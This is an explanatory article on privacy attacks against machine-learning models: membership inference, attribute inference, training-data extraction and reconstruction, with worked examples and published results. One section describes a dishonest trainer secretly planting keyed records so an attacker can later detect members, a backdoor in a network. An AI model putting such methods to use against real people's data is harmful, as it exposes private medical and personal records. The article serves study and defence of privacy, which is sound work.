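# Membership inference and training-data extraction attacks on deep learning models

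## What a trained model can reveal, and how the attacks are classified

Membership inference and training-data extraction are attacks on the privacy of the data used to train a machine-learning model. A hospital or company that trains a model usually keeps the training records private and releases only the model, or a service that answers queries with it. But someone who studies the model's answers, or the numbers inside it, can sometimes work out that a particular person's record was in the training data, fill in a missing detail of that record, or recover whole passages of text. The best-known early attack on neural networks dates from 2016, and the idea behind it goes back to a 2008 genetics paper. Researchers now treat these attacks as a threat but also use them to measure leakage, since a successful attack shows that a model has retained information about individuals.

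### How a model learns from records

Suppose a hospital holds the discharge records of 10,000 patients. Each record lists the patient's age, sex, diagnoses, medicines, length of stay and main procedure. The hospital wants a program that predicts the procedure from the other fields. It starts with a neural network, which is in effect a very long formula with many adjustable numbers, called *parameters*. The formula uses the other fields in a record to calculate a probability for each possible procedure. The parameters are random at first, so the probabilities are useless. Training adjusts the parameters to make the probabilities more accurate.

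To adjust the parameters, the hospital needs a score for how wrong a prediction is, called the *loss*. A common choice is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right answer. The loss is about 0.11 if the model gave 0.9 to the procedure the patient really had, and about 1.61 if it gave 0.2. The *gradient* of the loss is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry is the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter grew a little. Moving every parameter a small step in the direction opposite to the sign of its entry therefore lowers the loss. In *stochastic gradient descent*, the training program picks a small random batch of records, averages their gradients, takes a step, and repeats with the next batch, usually passing through the whole dataset many times.

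Every training record thus pulls on the parameters again and again, while the record of a patient outside the dataset never does. After training, the loss is usually lower on the hospital's own 10,000 patients than on new ones. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, define the difference as

average loss on fresh records from the same population − average loss on the training records,

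with both averages taken over all the training sets that the hospital might have drawn. This is the *generalization gap*. If the loss averages 0.2 on the training patients and 0.9 on new ones, the gap is 0.7. A model with a large gap *overfits*: it has adapted to quirks of its own 10,000 records that do not carry over to anyone else.

### Four things an attacker may want

Suppose an insurer has obtained the record of a patient, Anna. *Membership inference* is the attempt to determine whether that record was in a model's training data, which would make it a *member*, or not, which would make it a *non-member*. If the model was trained on an ordinary hospital's patients, membership shows only that Anna once stayed there. But if the hospital trained it only on patients of its HIV clinic, membership reveals her diagnosis even if her record doesn't mention it. NIST (2025), the US standards institute,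 gives the example of a study of patients with a rare disease, and *Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data*, by Dwork, Smith and colleagues, mentions the records of an abortion clinic.

Domingo-Ferrer (2025), in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*, doubts that the harm is often real. An attacker who knows only someone's age, job and postcode may find a matching member, but that member could be another person with the same traits, so the target can plausibly deny being in the data. Only a dataset that covers the whole population rules this out, and membership in such a dataset reveals nothing new. The objection is stronger against an attacker who knows a few traits than against the insurer with Anna's complete record, because a record with more fields is less likely to match another person's. Domingo-Ferrer also grants that membership discloses the disease when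 everyone in the dataset has it.

In *attribute inference*, the attacker has most of Anna's record and uses the model to guess the rest. If the insurer doesn't know her HIV status, it can write two versions of the record, one positive and one negative, and test which one the model treats more like a member. Domingo-Ferrer calls this series of membership tests the most obvious strategy. The harm is clearer than with membership inference because the attacker learns a medical fact.

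*Extraction* concerns generative models, which produce the same kind of data they were trained on. Suppose the hospital trains one on its discharge letters to help doctors write new ones. A user types the opening of a letter, and the model continues with the letter that a doctor once wrote about Anna. Here the attacker may need to know very little beforehand. This is possible because of *memorization*, the encoding of specific training data in the model's parameters, beyond the general patterns it learned. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) argue in *The Files are in the Computer* that memorization happens during training and that a copied output is only a symptom of it. Cooper (2026) adds in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that not all memorized data can be extracted. The model may therefore still contain Anna's letter even if a thousand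 prompts fail to produce it.

In a *reconstruction* attack, the attacker calculates training data from the model's parameters or gradients, so the model doesn't have to generate it. For example, if the hospital publishes the average age of 100 patients, and then the average of 101 after Anna arrives, anyone can work out the total age of each group and subtract to get hers. A network's parameters depend on the training records in a much more complicated way, but they are also the result of a calculation, and under some conditions an attacker can reverse it. Reconstruction does the same harm as extraction, and it can work on models that never output anything like a record.

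Sources name and group these attacks differently. NIST classifies attribute inference as a form of reconstruction. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks that exploit explanations of a model's decisions, calls it "partial inversion", while *Securing AI Systems* (2025), a guide to known attacks, treats it as a separate category. Cooper and Grimmelmann use "reconstruction" for any method of getting training data out of a model, including prompting. "Model extraction" means copying the model itself rather than extracting its training data.

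### Facts about Anna and facts about patients

A useful model lets people draw conclusions about patients it never trained on, and some of those conclusions are sensitive. If the hospital's data show a strong link between a visible trait and a genetic disposition to some disease, anyone who sees that Anna has the trait can guess that she has the disposition. The guess works just as well for Boris, who has the trait but has never been to the hospital. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) point out in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* that the maker of a model that generalizes cannot prevent such inferences, because the correlation holds for the whole population, whichever sample the maker used.

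Dwork and colleagues call this "the attack that isn't". Their usual example is smoking: research showed that smoking causes cancer, so anyone who learns that a man smokes can infer that his risk is raised, whether or not he took part in the research. The distinction came up in a public dispute over the 2020 US census. Kenny and colleagues had predicted voters' ethnicity from surname and address, and found the predictions about as accurate with the Census Bureau's new privacy protection as without it. They took this as a sign that the protection might fall short. Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, replied that the predictor captures a relation between names, places and ethnicity, and that its prediction for a person can change when she moves. Protecting individual answers was never meant to remove that relation.

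*Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning* (Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr, 2018) defines a model's leakage as what an attacker can learn about the training records from this model but could not have learned from other models trained on other data from the same distribution. Measuring leakage therefore requires trying the same attack on non-members. If an attacker guesses a hidden diagnosis correctly for 80% of the training patients and about 80% of non-members, the attacker has learned a general medical pattern from the model and nothing specific to the training patients.

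*Property inference* falls between the two. The attacker tries to learn a fact about the whole dataset, such as the share of patients who belong to some ethnic group. Domingo-Ferrer considers it a minor risk to individuals, except when a dataset describes only one person, as with the health measurements on a single smartphone.

### The origin in pooled DNA

*Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures* (Homer, Szelinger and colleagues, 2008) showed that averages over many people's genetic data can still reveal individuals. Geneticists looking for the causes of a disease compare many people at hundreds of thousands of SNPs, sites where human genomes commonly differ. They had long published the frequency of each variant among their participants, assuming that averaging over so many people hid every individual.

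Their method needs the target's own genotype, the variant frequencies in the pool, and the frequencies in a reference population of similar ancestry. A person has two copies of the genome, so her own frequency *Y* at a given site is 0, 0.5 or 1. Write *M* for the frequency in the pool and *Pop* for the frequency in the reference population. The test computes, at each site,

D = |Y − Pop| − |Y − M|,

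which is positive when the person is closer to the pool than to the population at large. Take a site where Anna has *Y* = 1, the population stands at 0.30 and the pool at 0.31. Then D = 0.70 − 0.69 = 0.01, which by itself means nothing. But if Anna is in the pool she has nudged every site slightly towards herself, and the nudges add up. The test statistic is the mean of D divided by its standard deviation and multiplied by the square root of the number of sites. With 500,000 sites that multiplier is about 707.

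Homer and colleagues tried the test on DNA they had mixed in the laboratory. In every mixture of more than 40 people, it identified all the contributors, including those who supplied around 0.2% of the DNA, with no false positives. It separated contributors from non-contributors equally well with a tenth of the sites. The errors occurred in two-person mixtures, where close relatives of a contributor also tested positive. Laboratory mixtures are noisy, and the team chose them as the harder problem, so published frequency tables should be easier to attack.

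NIH (2008), the US health research agency, removed the aggregate files of individual studies from its public databases on 25 August 2008, four days before the paper's publication date. The Wellcome Trust in Britain also changed its access policy. The NIH restriction lasted about a decade. NIH's *Protecting Participants, Empowering Researchers* (2018) describes it as a precaution while the agency assessed the risk, and NIH's *GSR update FAQs* cite a May 2019 notice that returned the results of most studies to open access.

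### Counting hits and false alarms

Attacks on models seldom do as well as the DNA test, so it matters how one counts their mistakes. Yeom and colleagues describe the standard trial as a game. Train a model on a random sample of records. Flip a coin, and depending on how it falls hand the attacker either a training record or a fresh one from the same population. The attacker, who has access to the model, says which it is. Here are invented results for 2,000 rounds:

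| | Attack says "member" | Attack says "non-member" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Non-members | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of members that the attack labels as members, here 600 of 1,000, or 0.6. Some papers call it *recall*. The *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of non-members that the attack wrongly labels as members, here 0.2. *Accuracy* is the share of all labels that are correct, here (600 + 800) / 2,000 = 0.7. *Advantage* is TPR minus FPR, here 0.4. Random guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5 and an advantage of zero. With equal numbers of members and non-members, advantage equals 2 × accuracy − 1.

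*Precision* is the share of "member" verdicts that are correct, here 600 of 800, or 0.75. Unlike TPR and FPR, it depends on the proportion of members among the people tested. Suppose the insurer tests 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 are members. With the same TPR and FPR, the attack flags 600 members and 19,800 non-members, and precision falls to 3%. Experiments nearly always test equal numbers of members and non-members, so a real attacker's precision may be much lower than the published figure.

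Most attacks compute a score for each record and label the record a member if the score is above a threshold. The TPR and FPR depend on the threshold. The *AUC* summarizes all thresholds in one number, the chance that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. If three members score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and three non-members score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the member scores higher in seven of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 0.78, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

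### The reference-model attack

A trained model summarizes many people's records, as a table of variant frequencies does. Homer and colleagues had a ready baseline for how the summary looks when the target is absent, but an attacker on a neural network does not. Shokri and colleagues had the attacker build one by training what they call "shadow models"; a plainer name is *reference models*. The attack on the hospital's model works as follows.

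1. The attacker collects records that resemble the hospital's, for example from other hospitals.
2. With these the attacker trains several reference models, by the same method or through the same commercial service that the hospital used. The attacker knows exactly which records went into each.
3. The attacker queries every reference model with its own training records and with an equal number of records it has not seen, and labels the resulting lists of probabilities "in" and "out".
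4. On these labelled lists the attacker trains another model, the attack model, to tell "in" from "out". There is a separate one for each procedure, because typical probabilities differ from one procedure to the next.
5. Finally the attacker submits Anna's record to the hospital's model and passes the answer to the attack model, which returns a probability that she is a member.

The attack relies on the observation that similar models trained the same way on similar data treat their own training records similarly. Step 1 can use synthetic records instead of real data. Shokri and colleagues also generated records by starting from random ones, changing a few fields at a time, and keeping each change that did not lower the target model's confidence. This took an average of 156 queries per finished record.

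They tried the attack on models trained by Google's and Amazon's commercial services, which did not disclose what sort of model they built. One task was to sort 10,000 shoppers into 100 purchasing styles from the products they had bought. Against the Google model the attack reached a precision of 0.935 and a recall of 0.994, which with a half-and-half line-up implies an FPR of about 7%. With made-up records precision slipped only to 0.896, but recall dropped to 0.526. (The paper's introduction gives "accuracy" of 94% for Google and 74% for Amazon; the detailed results show that these are median precisions across the classes.)

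Shokri and colleagues also tested the hospital example on real data, using 67,330 records of hospital stays in Texas. The models they attacked predicted which of 100 procedures a patient had undergone. Against a Google model trained on 10,000 of the records, the attack's overall precision was 0.657. A neural network that they trained themselves leaked more, and the attack reached a TPR of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.83. When that network returned only the most likely procedure, without probabilities, the attack's accuracy was still 0.73.

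Other models leaked almost nothing. Precision was 0.503 for a model that predicts from census data whether someone earns over $50,000, and 0.517 for one that reads handwritten digits. Both did nearly as well on new data as on their training data. On the shopping data, precision also fell to 0.505 when the model had two purchasing styles to choose from instead of 100. With fewer classes, the model overfits less but also returns fewer numbers for the attacker to study, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of overfitting. Leakage also depends on more than the gap between accuracy on training data and on new data. The Google model leaked more than one of the Amazon models, even though its gap was smaller. It was right on nearly 100% of its training shoppers and 66% of new ones, compared with 100% and 50% for the Amazon model.

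### What the attacker can see, do and know

The attacker in these experiments sees only the model's outputs, attacks after training has finished, and does not interfere with the model or its training. Nasr and colleagues classified attacks using a scheme in which each of these conditions can vary.

Attacks are classified first by what the attacker observes. With *black-box* access, the attacker can submit any record and see the model's output. With *white-box* access, the attacker also has the parameters, as happens when the hospital offers the model for download, and can compute anything from them. A black-box attacker who knows the right answer for Anna can often work out the loss on her record from the output probabilities. Computing the gradient of that loss ordinarily requires the parameters, and Nasr and colleagues found the gradient most revealing.

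Attacks also differ in the kind of training they target. Some target a finished model. If the attacker has versions from before and after the hospital updated it with new patients, comparing them can expose the new patients in particular. Other attacks target a model that is still being trained, as in *federated learning*, where several hospitals train one model together without pooling their records. A central server sends out the current parameters, each hospital trains them further on its own patients' records and sends the result back, and the server averages the results. This repeats for many rounds. If the server is the attacker, it sees every hospital's contribution separately. A dishonest hospital sees only the averages, but it sees them in every round.

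A *passive* attacker only observes, while an *active* attacker interferes with the training and so must take part in it. For example, a dishonest hospital could alter its contribution so that the shared model does worse on Anna's record. If another hospital has her record, its next round of training will correct the damage abruptly; otherwise, the model will recover only gradually.

Finally, attacks differ in what the attacker knows beforehand. Some attackers already have confirmed members and non-members and can train an attack model on them directly, which Nasr and colleagues call the *supervised* case. In the *unsupervised* case, the attacker has records that include some members but doesn't know which they are, and must sort the records into two groups by how the model responds to them. An attacker without confirmed members can train reference models instead, because the attacker knows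 which records were used to train them.

Some combinations of these conditions are impossible. Participants in ordinary federated learning receive the model's parameters, so an attacker among them has white-box access from the start. An attacker with black-box access to a finished model cannot interfere with its training, because the training is already over.

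## Overfitting as the explanation, 2017 to 2020

Shokri and colleagues found that overfitted models tend to leak more, though with exceptions. Yeom and colleagues then proved that a generalization gap always gives an attacker some advantage, and that a model with almost no gap can still reveal nearly all the members of its training set. The second proof assumes a dishonest trainer, so it left open how much an honestly trained model leaks when it generalizes well.

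### An attack built on the gap

Yeom and colleagues analysed their coin-flip game mathematically. The fresh record comes from the whole population, so it is occasionally a training record too. With this choice, the record alone gives no information about the coin flip, so any advantage must come from the model.

Suppose the loss on a record can never exceed some number B. The attacker submits the record, works out the loss, and answers "non-member" with probability loss/B and "member" otherwise. A record with a loss of B/4, for instance, gets the answer "member" three times in four. The advantage follows in a few lines:

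1. Averaged over members, the probability of the answer "non-member" is the average training loss divided by B. So TPR = 1 − (average training loss)/B.
2. Averaged over fresh records, it is the average fresh loss divided by B. So FPR = 1 − (average fresh loss)/B.
3. Subtracting the second from the first gives

advantage = (average fresh loss − average training loss)/B = generalization gap/B.

This is their Theorem 2. With the simplest classifier loss, which is 0 when the model is right and 1 when it is wrong, B = 1 and the gap is training accuracy minus test accuracy. Suppose the hospital's model predicts the right procedure for 100% of its training patients and 80% of new ones. The attacker answers "member" whenever the model is right, which gives a TPR of 1, an FPR of 0.8 and an advantage of 0.20. In a balanced test, 60% of the attacker's answers are correct.

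An insurer would learn little about Anna this way, because 44% of the "member" verdicts in that balanced test are false. The theorem matters because it guarantees that whenever accuracy drops by 20 points on new data, some attacker has an advantage of at least 0.20. It sets no upper limit on that advantage. If accuracy doesn't drop at all, this attacker gains no advantage, but others still might.

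The same paper bounds an attacker's advantage against models trained with differential privacy. It also extends the analysis to attribute inference, where the advantage depends on both the generalization gap and the hidden attribute's influence on the model's output.

### Using the size of the error

Some models predict a number, such as a patient's dose of the blood thinner warfarin. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve around zero, with a standard deviation of σ_S on training records and a larger one, σ_D, on new records. An attacker who knows both can check which curve is higher at the error the model actually made. This amounts to answering "member" when the error is smaller than the point where the curves cross. With r = σ_D/σ_S, Theorem 3 gives

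advantage = erf(r·c) − erf(c), where c = √(ln r / (r² − 1)).

Here erf(x/√2) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity lies within x standard deviations of its mean. If errors are twice as large on new records, r = 2 and c ≈ 0.48, and the curves cross at 1.36σ_S. About 83% of members and 50% of non-members have errors smaller than this in magnitude, so the advantage is about 0.32. The advantage is zero at r = 1 and approaches 1 as r grows.

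Developers often publish only one error figure. An attacker who knows only σ_S can use it as the cutoff. At r = 2, this classifies 68% of members and 38% of non-members as members, an advantage of 0.30. On real data, including the records of 4,819 warfarin patients, this attacker did much better than the formula predicts. The training errors were more tightly clustered around zero than in a normal distribution, so a low cutoff worked well. When the attacker knew both error figures, theory and experiment roughly agreed.

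Yeom and colleagues then tried a threshold attack on convolutional networks, the standard image classifiers at the time. The networks were trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, sets of small colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes. The attacker needs one query and the model's average training loss. Yeom and colleagues compared the attack with the reference-model attack of Shokri and colleagues, which can require hundreds of extra models.

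| Images | Precision, one query | Precision, reference models |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.505 | 0.517 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.694 | 0.72 to 0.74 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.874 | above 0.99 |

Recall was above 0.99 in every case, but the one-query attack also produced many false positives. With equal numbers of members and non-members, it must have wrongly flagged about 98% of non-members on MNIST, 44% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100. Still, it performed nearly as well as the attack using reference models on two of the three datasets, which suggests that much of the signal the reference models captured was simply low loss on training data.

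The networks had little training data. Yeom and colleagues took 15,000 images from each CIFAR set and trained on half, or about 75 images per class for CIFAR-100. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) objects that several studies of these attacks overfitted their models on purpose, while real developers use large, varied datasets and try to make their models generalize. The objection doesn't affect the theorems, but it makes figures like 0.874 weak evidence about a carefully trained model.

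### How well the gap predicts leakage

Newer experiments support the link between overfitting and leakage. *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026) found that most attacks become more accurate as the generalization gap grows. Rahmani, Jafari Siavoshani and Rohban (2026), in *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective*, ran a stronger attack on more than 1,000 image classifiers with the same architecture and training images. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the attack's true positive rate rose clearly with the gap, and the gap predicted that rate better than test accuracy did.

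But models with the same gap between training and test accuracy differed by up to a factor of ten in the attack's true-positive rate (TPR). Two models in the paper's tables differ even more. One, stopped early in training, had a training accuracy of 86% and a test accuracy of 68.3%, a gap of 17.7 points. The attack's TPR on it was 0.16%, barely better than guessing. The other, trained to the end on randomly mirrored and partly blanked-out images, had accuracies of 98.9% and 81.4%, a gap of 17.5 points, and the TPR was 4.61%. Rahmani and colleagues noticed the same tendency across their 1,000 models, where the more accurate model at a given gap usually leaks more.

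They also found that such random alterations of the training images, called *data augmentation*, can improve accuracy and privacy together. Combining all the methods they tried raised test accuracy from 76.6% to 89.2% and cut the TPR from 19.56% to 0.18%. The gap shrank from 23 points to 6, but that may not fully explain the drop in TPR, because augmentation also means the model rarely trains on the exact image the attacker is asking about.

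Developers have a better predictor of leakage than the generalization gap. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) used the rate at which a simple loss attack correctly rejects non-members. This rate predicted leakage reliably for models with gaps from near zero to over 50 points.

### A dishonest trainer

To show that a model can leak without overfitting, Yeom and colleagues imagined a trainer who secretly works with the attacker. This could happen if the hospital used closed-source training software that someone had tampered with. The trainer and attacker share a few secret keys. Each key defines a function F that turns any record into a random-looking record, and a function G that turns any record into a random-looking label.

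1. For every training record x and every key, the trainer adds an artificial record F(x) with the label G(x).
2. The trainer trains the network as usual on the real and artificial records together.
3. To test whether Anna is a member, the attacker computes F of her record under each key and submits the results to the model.
4. If the model returns the matching label G every time, the attacker answers "member".

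If Anna is not a member, the model was not trained on her scrambled records and can match the labels only by luck. With ten classes and three keys, the chance of that is one in a thousand. Ordinary users never notice, because nobody without the keys would submit such meaningless inputs.

Theorem 4 makes this precise for an idealized version, an ordinary model plus a lookup table for the scrambled inputs. With k keys and M possible labels, the advantage is 1 − M^(−k), minus the tiny probability that a fresh record is also a training record. The possible increase in the gap is almost as small. It comes mainly from the chance that a real record coincides with a scrambled one, which is at most kn/2^d for d-bit inputs and n training records. The theorem assumes that a record's features determine its label, since otherwise two records with the same features but different labels would trigger the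 same response.

A real network has to learn the artificial records instead of looking them up, and small networks could not learn them. Once the networks were large enough, the attack with three keys reached an advantage of at least 0.9 on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 0.98 on CIFAR-100. The tampering lowered accuracy by 1.4 points on MNIST, 4.7 on CIFAR-10 and 3.1 on CIFAR-100. The larger MNIST networks had a generalization gap below 0.02 and the larger CIFAR-100 networks had one of at least 0.8, yet the attack identified nearly all the training members of both.

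The construction proves that a small train-test gap on ordinary records cannot certify a model as safe, and it shows that networks have room to store a fact about every training record while still performing their task. In a sense the tampered model does overfit, since it does very well on the scrambled records it trained on and no better than chance on other scrambled records. The usual gap misses this because it is measured only on real records. An honest trainer plants no artificial records, so the construction is better evidence of the limits of the measure, and of the risk of untrusted software, than of what a normal network retains.

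In the journal version of the paper, *Overfitting, robustness, and malicious algorithms*, Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2020) found that a well-intentioned defence can also make membership inference easier. Small, invisible changes to an image can make a classifier mislabel it, so developers train on images altered in that way. This training pushes the boundary between classes away from the training images, but less reliably away from new ones. An attacker who estimated the distance from an image to the nearest boundary could predict membership with up to 90% accuracy on a standard image dataset. This is partly another kind of overfitting, because resistance to altered images often generalizes worse than ordinary accuracy, but the distance revealed significantly more about membership than this weaker generalization alone.

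### Exposed records in models that generalize well

Long, Bindschaedler and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Membership Inferences on Well-Generalized Learning Models*, studied attacks on honestly trained models whose training and test accuracies were within 0.01 of each other. They targeted only records with few neighbours, reasoning that if a record closely resembles many others, a model trained on those will produce much the same output for it whether or not it was in the training data. To find unusual records, they compared the outputs of reference models just before conversion to probabilities, because a model may represent a record with unusual raw features much as it represents other records.

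For each selected record, they trained reference models without it and measured each model's loss on that record. If the target model's loss was lower than nearly all of these, they inferred that the record was a member. Yeom and colleagues used the same threshold for every record, but a loss of 0.5 may be high for a typical patient's record and suspiciously low for a very unusual one.

They tested every selected record against 100 models, half of them trained on it. From 20,000 MNIST images, they selected 16. At their standard cutoff, with a nominal false positive rate of 1%, the attack made 591 correct "member" verdicts out of a possible 800 and 42 false ones, for a precision of 93% and a recall of 74%. The actual false positive rate was about 5%. A much stricter cutoff still gave 195 correct verdicts and no false ones.

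The results on personal data were weaker. For 13 people in a census dataset, the attack found 34 of 650 memberships, with 12 false positives. For five patients in a breast-cancer dataset, it found eight of 250, with one false positive, so the paper's 89% precision for cancer patients is based on nine positive predictions.

A model can expose a few records while its accuracy gap stays small, because the gap is an average over thousands of records. Each MNIST model trained on 10,000 images, including about eight of the 16 vulnerable ones. Even if a model were always right about those eight when it trained on them and always wrong otherwise, they would add only 0.0008 to the gap.

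Longer training made the attack more effective without changing the gap between training and test accuracy. After 1,000 rounds, accuracy was 97% on the training images and 96% on new ones, and the attack's recall was 6%. After 10,000 rounds, accuracy was 99% and 98%, and recall was 74%, though the selected images differed somewhat between the two tests. A mild penalty on large parameters, a common remedy for overfitting, reduced the number of vulnerable images from 52 to one. The attack still detected that image in about 55% of the models trained on it, with no false alarms.

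Long and colleagues also carried out some attacks without submitting the target record, by finding other inputs whose predictions shift when the target is in the training data. For one person in the census data, querying these inputs identified 14% of the models trained on that person's record, again with no false alarms, while querying the record itself identified none at the same cutoff. For an MNIST image, querying the image itself worked far better. Blocking queries about known training records wouldn't stop the indirect attack.

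Khalil, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting*, studied the same question in a larger image classifier. The training images that a loss attack identified at an FPR of 1% mostly lay at the edges of their classes, such as a cat behind a red net and a tiny bird in a wide blue sky. The network's prediction often depended on the odd detail, such as the net.

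This fits Long and colleagues' account but is not a clean test of it, because the model that Khalil and colleagues describe as not overfitted still scored 99.85% on its training data and 91.78% on new data. By Theorem 2, that gap of 8 points guarantees an advantage of 0.08. The measured advantage was 0.154, nearly twice what an attack could gain from right and wrong answers alone. Khalil and colleagues also report an exception to the usual pattern with *label smoothing*, which trains a model to give the right answer a probability somewhat below 1. It widened the gap on CIFAR-10 only slightly, from 12.1 to 13.5 points, but raised the advantage from 0.22 to 0.37, perhaps because the model learned to give its training images a recognizable set of probabilities.

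### Why rare examples may have to be memorized

If exposed records are mostly odd ones, a developer might hope to stop the model from memorizing them and lose nothing. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argued that this can cost accuracy. The argument needs a way to measure memorization for a single record. Train many models with the record and many without it, and take

memorization = P(right label when trained with the record) − P(right label when trained without it).

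If models predict Anna's procedure correctly 95% of the time when trained with her record and 20% of the time when trained without it, her score is 0.75. An attacker who answers "member" whenever the model is right has the same advantage on Anna. Averaged over records and training sets, the score equals the generalization gap in accuracy. A gap of 0.20 might therefore mean that every record scores 0.20, or that a fifth of them score 1 and the rest 0. The definition covers only labels, so a model with a high score on Anna's procedure may not have stored her age or her medicines.

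Feldman treats each class as a mixture of many subpopulations. Photographs labelled "bird", for example, show different species, from different angles, in foliage or in flight. A few of these subpopulations are common and many are rare, a pattern statisticians call a *long tail*. In a training set of n pictures, some subpopulations will appear exactly once. Memorizing the label of such a picture improves accuracy on others like it if its subpopulation makes up about 1/n of all pictures, but is useless if the picture is an outlier of a kind that will never come up again. A single example doesn't show which case applies, so the model has to memorize the outliers too in order to benefit from the useful examples.

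The cost of not doing so depends on how common a subpopulation is likely to be, given that it appeared once. A subpopulation with frequency α appears exactly once in n draws with probability nα(1 − α)^(n−1). Weighting each possible frequency by this probability gives an expected frequency of

τ = E[α²(1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(n−1)].

Each training example that is the only one from its subpopulation, and that the model gets wrong, adds τ to the model's expected error compared with the best possible learner. Feldman calculates the added error for n = 50,000 examples from 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the tenth most common is a tenth as frequent as the first. In this case τ is about 0.47/n, and about 17% of the examples are the only ones from their subpopulations. With ten classes, a model that guesses at random on these examples gets 90% of them wrong, which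 adds 0.17 × 0.9 × 0.47, or about 7 percentage points, to its error. The best possible error in this setting is about 15%.

The result holds only if the model cannot predict the label from the rest of the data, and if learning one example helps with others from the same subpopulation. If few subpopulations have frequencies near 1/n, not memorizing adds almost no error. Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested the theory on image datasets by estimating which labels the models had memorized, and found that removing those examples from the training data lowered accuracy significantly. Stronger evidence came from pairs of similar, unusual images, one in the training set and one in the test set. Removing the training image sharply reduced accuracy on the test image and hardly affected anything else.

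Researchers still dispute whether typical datasets resemble those the theory assumes. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, says it is unclear how far the theoretical settings carry over. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) tests this more directly on a version of the ImageNet photograph collection in which some classes have few training images. With a penalty that suppressed memorization, the network failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 training images, while larger classes improved in some cases but not others. The effect is in the direction Feldman predicted. But 80 images are far more than one, so either memorization matters well beyond single examples or the penalty also blocked other kinds of learning.

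*Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (2026) defines tail examples as atypical rather than infrequent. For example, a strangely written 3 belongs to a common class, but in the paper's analysis a network can recognize it only by memorizing its peculiarities. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) proposes that memorizing rare features also helps a model handle new combinations of them.

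*Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (2025) analyses problems in which each feature of an example is only weakly related to new cases. A model with very few examples of some kind must then memorize almost all their features, not just their labels, to predict well. With more examples, it can average out the noise and retain less about each one. For a hospital, collecting more records of a rare condition would protect the patients who have it as well as improve the predictions.

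Long and colleagues had also suggested finding the outliers and dropping those that contribute little to accuracy. Feldman's argument shows that this is hard, because a hospital with only one patient of a certain kind can't tell from its own data whether it will see more like her.

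## Inferring a missing attribute, 2014 to 2026

In 2014, two years before the reference-model attack, researchers demonstrated attribute inference on a simple formula for choosing a dose of warfarin. Their guesses of the missing attribute were accurate, but they were nearly as accurate for patients outside the training data. Researchers have argued ever since about whether such guesses are a leak.

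### Genotypes from a dosing model

The right dose of warfarin can differ tenfold between patients. Too little fails to prevent clots, and too much causes bleeding. Variants of two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9, explain much of the difference. An international consortium therefore built a linear regression to predict a patient's dose from genotype, age, height, weight, race and other medicines. This formula multiplies each attribute by a fixed weight and adds up the results.

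Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014), in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, ran such a formula backwards. Their attacker knows the patient's real dose and some background, such as age and race, and wants the genotype. The attacker also knows how common each attribute value is and how large the formula's errors tend to be, which studies often publish. The attack has four steps:

1. Write out every complete record that agrees with the known facts.
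2. Run each one through the model to get a predicted dose.
3. Weight each record by how probable the real dose is, given the predicted one, and by how common its attribute values are.
4. Add up the weights for each genotype and choose the genotype with the largest total.

Suppose Anna takes 30 mg a week, and the model predicts 45, 32 and 20 mg for the three possible VKORC1 genotypes, with a typical error of 10 mg. If the errors follow a bell curve, the genotypes fit her dose with scores of 0.32, 0.98 and 0.61, where 1 is a perfect match. The attacker multiplies these scores by the genotypes' frequencies, say 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, to get weights of 0.13, 0.34 and 0.15, and chooses the second genotype because it has the highest weight.

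Fredrikson and colleagues trained the formula on 2,644 patients. Always guessing the most common VKORC1 genotype would be right for 36% of them, while the attack was right for up to 58%, about 5 percentage points below a model trained directly to predict the genotype. For CYP2C9, guessing the most common genotype was right 75% of the time, and neither the attack nor the directly trained model did better.

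They also ran the attack on 853 patients outside the training data. Accuracy on VKORC1 was only 3 points lower than for patients in the training data (the paper's introduction says 4), though a gap persisted when they split the data in other ways. So roughly 19 of the 22 points gained over guessing came from the relation between gene and dose, which exposes any patient whose dose the attacker knows.

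### Comparing members with non-members

Yeom and colleagues objected to measuring such attacks against the best guess an attacker could make without the model, because that counts general patterns as leakage. They defined attribute advantage as

P(right guess about a member) − P(right guess about a fresh record).

For VKORC1 this is about 0.03. They acknowledged that, under this definition, an attacker can raise the advantage by answering badly about people who seem to be non-members. They accepted this because such an attacker must be able to recognize members, which is itself a privacy loss.

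Their Theorem 5 covers a hidden attribute with two equally common values. Switching between the values changes the model's prediction by τ, the attribute's *influence*. The attacker tries both and picks the one whose prediction is closer to the real dose. This fails only if the model's error exceeds τ/2 in the direction of the wrong value. If errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the guess is right with probability ½ + ½·erf(τ/(2√2·σ)). With σ_S for members and σ_D for fresh records, subtraction gives

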